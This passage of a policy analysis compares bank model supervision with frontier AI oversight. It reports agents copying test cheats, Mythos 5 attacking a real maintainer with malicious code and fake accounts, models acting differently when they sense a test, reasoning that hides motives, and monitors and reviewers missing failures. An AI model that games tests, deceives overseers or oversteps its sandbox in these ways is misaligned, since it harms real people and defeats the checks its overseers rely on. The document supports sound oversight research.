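Each network contained one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 ordinary agents. A supervisor who tested agents only one at a time and found that 7% cheated would expect about 13 cheaters among the 191. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, 30% of the ordinary agents, or about 57, were cheating within a few rounds.

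The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, where other agents could copy it. A developer should remove such code from the record. Warnings also help if they come early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and to two after a second warning. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

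It is unclear how often this happens in real work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Models also differ. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a supervisor can infer little about other models or settings from one good result.

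The main change for developers would be to test agents in groups of the size they plan to use, where the agents can see each other's graded work. Vaid ran such tests from a university, mostly with commercial models that anyone can pay to use. But an outsider cannot reproduce the groups that a developer runs internally without knowing how many agents there are and what they share, which is another reason to want an inventory.

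### Triggers and fallbacks

A bank might use missed payments to trigger revalidation, and a developer could use the number of incidents, the results of a fixed test or how quickly its models improve.

Given METR's figures, the limit should probably be well below the level that matters. If a developer has promised extra safeguards once progress doubles, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does not show whether it has to introduce them. With the limit at 1.5, the review would start while this was still uncertain. Saturated tests cause a different problem. If a review requires a five-point rise in score, a model that already scores 97% can never trigger one.

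Safeguards also need triggers for review. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, that Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months. A developer could send 50 planted requests for dangerous content through each of its products every day and review the filter whenever it blocked fewer than usual. The first day's test would show if a product had no filter at all. With the developer's consent, outside evaluators could also send planted requests through ordinary customer accounts.

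As a fallback, the developer could keep the previous model ready and practise withdrawing agents' permissions or stopping them. An evaluator can watch and time a drill. But the fallback must not share the fault. In Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% among agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% among agents running on the older gpt-4.1. Switching to the older model would therefore have done little to stop agents from copying the cheat. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can keep running a copy, so the developer cannot withdraw the model and every check has to come before release.

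### What frontier AI laws already require

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is due to apply from January 2027.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
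| Outside review | Expected under the voluntary code of practice, with exceptions | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators but need not use any | Much as in California |
| Changed models | Developers that follow the code update their risk report to the EU's AI Office | A new public report for a substantially modified model | Much as in California |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
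| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws requires a developer to get an authority's approval before releasing a model, and none sets a standard for repeated testing or for testing agents in groups. California partly covers internal models by requiring large developers to send the state, every three months by default, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

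For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million, or about ten minutes' revenue, in California. The US federal government relies on promises. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

### Supervision without a supervisor's powers

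Banks answer their supervisors' questions because refusing can have serious consequences. A bank cannot operate without a licence, and a supervisor that distrusts its capital model can refuse permission to use it or demand more capital. The largest banks also have examiners on site all year. A frontier developer needs no licence. The METR staff in Anthropic's offices resemble resident examiners, but they are there at the company's invitation, and METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR lacks authority rather than money, since donors committed around $71 million to it within six months this year.

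Harker's argument that bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI was about banks, where supervisors have those powers. The EU comes closest to having them over AI developers. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. New York has placed its new AI office within its financial supervisor, the Department of Financial Services, which investigated Apple Card.

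Capital requirements are the hardest supervisory power to imitate for frontier AI, because they make a bank hold extra capital in advance when there are doubts about its model. Limits on use could serve part of the same purpose. A developer with weak evidence about a model would have to give it fewer tools, users or agents, and could have those limits relaxed by producing better evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more basic objection to talk of audits, which is that auditors need a standard to audit against and nobody has yet agreed on what a developer must do to keep control of its models. Companies' safety claims are also too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rather see outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can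 judge both the companies and the investigators.

This is a good argument against copying the parts of bank supervision that check compliance with a settled rule. It is a weaker argument against the demands in this section, because an inventory, a consistency test or an experiment with 256 agents produces evidence even without agreement on how safe is safe enough. Bank supervisors also asked for independent validation long before they had worked out how to judge machine learning.

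Whether to publish the evidence is a harder question. Bank examiners keep most of what they learn about a particular bank confidential, and the public relies on their legal mandate. METR has no such mandate, so readers who cannot see its evidence can rely only on its reputation. But Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster. If McCandlish is right, publishing them would speed up what METR was measuring.

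A public authority that could read the full text would avoid this choice. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would produce the evidence from one date, while a permanent right of access, like a bank examiner's, would also cover the next model.

Until an authority has that right, only some of the demands can be met without the developer's consent. Researchers with ordinary accounts can already test released models for consistency and run them in groups. The developer has to agree to inventories, approval of changes, fallback drills and any challenge that involves unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose, but a developer with worse things to reveal could keep evaluators out.

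## Which supervisory demands would give false assurance about frontier AI

A developer could meet some of the demands that supervisors make of banks, honestly and in full, and still have little idea what its model will do. Four of these demands are tempting because they are familiar and take fairly little effort to meet: a list of the inputs that drive the model, the model's own explanation of its reasoning, a test record without failures, and sign-off by a board or a human reviewer. Each works in finance under conditions that are often absent in frontier AI.

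### A list of key drivers

A credit score may have 12 inputs or 60, and each means something by itself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat an example in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The customer can dispute the driving history, and a validator can ask whether location stands in for ethnicity. Attribution tools often misrank correlated inputs, but people at least know what each input refers to.

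A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token means little outside its sentence. If a loan file contains the phrase "has not missed a payment", a tool that removes one word at a time will rank "not" as the most important word, because removing it reverses the meaning. In a file with the phrase "did not provide accounts", "not" again ranks highest, but here it counts against the applicant. Averaging SHAP values over many loan files, as analysts do for credit scores, would produce little more than a ranking of common words.

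Each token in a file can be treated as known or missing, so a file of 3,000 tokens has 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 904 digits. Any tool can try only a minute fraction of them.

Such a list is even less useful for agents, because they write much of their own input. When an agent has worked for hours and is nearing the limit on how much text it can process at once, the software has it summarise its progress and continue from the summary. Listing the summary as the cause of the agent's next action would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why the agent wrote that summary.

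A developer could reply that it can change whole passages instead of single words, for example by deleting the paragraph about an expired guarantee and checking whether the model's summary of the loan file changes. This is a good reply, but it replaces the list with a what-if test that covers only the passages someone thought to change. An outside evaluator could make the test more convincing by choosing the passages, writing down the expected effect of each change and then trying the changes on new files. If the model responds as predicted in 95 files out of 100, the evaluator has learned something about how the model uses guarantees.

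### Looking for drivers inside the model

Interpretability researchers look for the drivers of a model's output in its internal calculations. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers try to find patterns in these numbers that represent recognisable ideas, then work out how one pattern leads to another.

Anthropic's circuit tracing does this for single prompts. Its post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits, even for prompts of tens of words. If 50 words took three hours and the effort grew in proportion, 5,000 words of an agent's reasoning would take 300 hours. Anthropic said it would have to improve the method, and perhaps use AI to help make sense of the results.

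Researchers disagree about how far this work can go. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the field misread early evidence as showing hopeless tangles. In one old image model, for instance, a neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Both may be partly right, since researchers can know what individual neurons respond to without knowing how they all combine to produce a decision.

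Two leading interpretability teams have changed their aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind was giving up the pursuit of complete understanding for work it could test on today's models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly pursued a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of misbehaviour. A supervisor who demanded a complete account of how a frontier model works would be asking for something that these specialists cannot supply and no longer treat as their first priority.

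Incomplete methods have still helped with audits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild them from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was in a test but did not say so. Because the training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, even if they are false, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

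AI agents also investigated a model that researchers had deliberately given bad behaviour, and those that could use the new method did better than those that relied on the alternatives. A supervisor could make this kind of exercise a standard. An outside body would plant faults in copies of a developer's model and ask the interpretability team to find them. If the team found 18 of 20 with few false alarms, its report of no faults in the real model would give some assurance, but very little if it had found only four. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, so even 18 out of 20 could overstate the team's ability to find real ones.

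### The model's own account of its reasoning

When a loan officer overrides a credit score because the applicant's main customer has gone bankrupt, a colleague can look up the bankruptcy. When a lender uses a scorecard, the reasons in a refusal letter come from the same points that decided the refusal. In both cases, someone else can check the explanation against evidence other than the explainer's word.

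A language model's explanation is more text from the same model, with no guaranteed connection to the calculation that produced the answer. For example, Anthropic's circuit tracing showed that Claude added 36 and 59 using two paths at once, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it gave the school method of carrying the one.

A language model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin et al. (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25%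 of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

Both experiments used short questions and models that are now old. Current models write far longer reasoning, often called a chain of thought, while they work. Developers and evaluators read it to find out what an agent is planning, so its reliability matters much more than it did in 2023.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

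In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity exercises, with internet access deliberately allowed and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

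Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation to find out whether this belief explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

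After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. A supervisor who had only interviewed the model would have wrongly concluded that it would not attack.

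Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven that the institute compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the models were simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three of them. These were all cybersecurity exercises, so the rates may be quite different in other work.

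The reasoning that models wrote during the attacks was only slightly more reassuring. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that looked only for such thoughts would have missed the other 43% to 89%.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, when asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the exercise's designers, because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant. But many human programmers use AI assistants and keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this bias "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that favours finishing the task, though they lacked the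 information about training to confirm this.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes much the same fault in four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems after a misconfiguration connected their exercises to the internet. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, a monitor that Anthropic used to review transcripts would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one case, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

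### Why reading the reasoning is still worth doing

A model's written reasoning can still be useful. Järviniemi and colleagues say that it was "crucial" to understanding the incident at all. From it they could tell which models held back because an attack would be wrong and which gave up because it was too difficult. They could also see the bad arguments, which a person with time to check them could recognise as bad.

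A supervisor has good reason to act if an agent writes that it is about to deceive a maintainer, but learns much less if the agent writes nothing alarming, since a large share of attacking runs contained no thought about harm. It is therefore sensible to require that the reasoning be kept and read, but requiring that it contain nothing suspicious would give false assurance.

Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a developer rewards a model in training for reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write such reasoning without changing what it does.

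Before relying on a model's written reasoning, a supervisor would need to know how often it leads reviewers to the right verdict. Evaluators could collect 200 runs, 100 of them with known misbehaviour, and give reviewers only the written reasoning. Suppose reviewers detect 70 of the bad runs, but 95 when they can also see every action the agent took. The supervisor would then know to require the action logs as well. The developer should repeat the test for each new model, because one model's detection rate is weak evidence about its successor's. Comparing the reasoning with the model's activations could also help, provided that the method of reading the activations has passed its own test.

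### Three thousand clean runs

A bank can back-test a default model because defaults are common, the bank records them all, and no single one does much damage. The failures people fear most from frontier AI are rare, and a single one could cause unacceptable harm.

Suppose evaluators run an agent 3,000 times and see no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

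(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance is about 5% when p is 0.001, so the evaluators can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. A bank that finds no implausible answers in 3,000 loan applications can infer the same limit. The bank can correct most of its remaining errors. But if people use a frontier model a billion times, the limit allows up to a million failures.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
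|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If each agent run cost $10, the runs in the third row would cost $30 million and those in the last row $30 billion. The developer would also have to finish them before replacing the model, and developers now replace models within months.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when they worked as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. This is reassuring evidence that the models do not sabotage such research often, but no test of a practical size could rule out rare sabotage.

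A developer can fairly answer that 0.1% is an upper limit and that the true rate may be zero. It can also add a monitor as a second defence. If the monitor stops 99% of failures, a million become 10,000. But this calculation holds only if the monitor catches the model's worst failures as reliably as the rest. When the model's faulty reasoning can also persuade the monitor, the failures it misses may be the most serious ones.

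The calculation also assumes that evaluators recognise every failure they see. If they notice only half, 3,000 apparently clean runs limit the failure rate to 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents. That count was too low, because the search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring.

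### Tests that do not resemble use

Even the 0.1% limit applies only to uses like those in the test. If an agent encountered a badly configured system in one use out of 100,000 and misbehaved in 21% of those cases, a billion uses would produce about 2,100 failures. The 21% is about the rate at which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in the institute's runs. Yet 3,000 runs drawn at random from ordinary use would have a 97% chance of including no badly configured system.

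Evaluators do better if they go looking for trouble. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent was failing at a cybersecurity exercise and could attack an outsider to get further. These were the shares of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason that it gave in the other runs for not going through with an attack:

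| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
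| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models have perfect records here, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. GPT-5.5 did often attack in the recreation of the July incident, where the agent was already about to submit its code. Its clean result in one test did not carry over to a very similar one. This is one reason UK AISI considers it much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than to find out what it can do.

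### Models that say they are being tested

Back-testing a bank's credit model doesn't affect whether borrowers repay their loans, but a frontier model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which can distort the results in either direction.

A test can overstate the danger if the model thinks its surroundings are fake, because it may then do things it would avoid in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret. A test can also understate the danger, because a model that suspects someone is checking its conduct may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a check in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time. Newer Claude models behaved much better and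 were also much more aware of being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had improved or had become better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree on this point. Both explanations could be true, and counting attacks cannot distinguish between them.

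Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Evaluators can't fix this by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test, because the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found that a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so.

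A developer might also try to dismiss a bad result by arguing that the model had detected the simulation. The July incident is a strong reason to reject this excuse, because Mythos 5's output also described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated.

A clean test record would be much stronger evidence if evaluators could show that the model cannot tell their tests from real work. They could mix test cases with records of real use, ask the model to sort them and publish its score. A score near 50% on an even mix would suggest that the model is guessing. Evaluators can also change the activations associated with being tested and see whether the model's conduct changes. If it still behaves well when it no longer seems to suspect a test, the developer has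 a better case that its good conduct is genuine. Nanda notes that in Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, a simple technique for steering activations worked better than complex methods.

### Sign-off by people who cannot judge the output

International standards for banks and insurers make boards and senior managers responsible for understanding the consequences and limitations of the models that set capital. This is reasonable, because a director can see without statistical training that defaults came in well above the model's forecast, and a loan officer who doubts a score can open the applicant's file. Sign-off gives some assurance when the person giving it could have noticed a mistake and refused.

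The best evidence in favour of human approval comes from the July incident. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes the institute's statement that a human maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. The maintainer could judge the code and had the power to reject it, despite pressure from what looked like several other people. But we can't infer from one success how often maintainers succeed, and a malicious change that a reviewer has wrongly approved may stay hidden for a long time.

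Frontier AI often lacks the conditions that helped this maintainer. The most obvious difficulty is volume. In Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, a first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken one person about 767,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work. Anthropic used Claude instead. This was probably the only practical choice, but a manager who signs off on the result is relying on one model's judgement of other models, some of which may share its faults.

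A reviewer can also lack the expertise to judge the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to devise training methods to reduce faults such as deception in a model. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours for the same task, and the researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best. A director with no background in the subject is unlikely to spot a flaw in a method that specialists could not match.

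That need not matter if something else can judge the result. In this experiment, public benchmarks measured whether each fault had become rarer, so nobody had to judge a method by how convincing it sounded. The paper cites a warning that AI systems doing research are more dangerous on tasks without such a measure, where flawed human judgement lets their errors through. Even with a score, a reviewer has to check how the model earned it, because the model may have cheated. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* records that in July 2026 the institute found cheating in all of its evaluations of cybersecurity skills.

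A reviewer's record in ordinary work is weak evidence of how well they review. Suppose one in 1,000 of the code changes that an agent proposes is harmful. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time, and the developer can truthfully report that a person approved every change. The developer can tell this reviewer from a careful one only by planting harmful changes, like an insurer that plants wrongly assessed claims to test its staff, and it must remove any that the reviewer approves. An outside evaluator should choose which changes to plant, because the developer could pick ones that are easy to spot.

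Reviewers will do better with work they can judge, such as small changes with a clear purpose and claims they can look up, and with enough time to judge it. They also need to be able to refuse approval without justifying the delay to the people who want the product released. If reviewers still miss most of the planted changes, more signatures will not help, and the developer has to reduce what the agent can do without a working check.

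A board can responsibly approve an AI system if it limits its approval to matters that directors can judge. Directors can know what the agents can access, who can stop them, how long stopping them took in the last drill, and how many planted faults the reviewers missed. If reviewers missed 80 of 100 planted faults, a director can see without understanding the model that it should not be editing the code that trains the next model.
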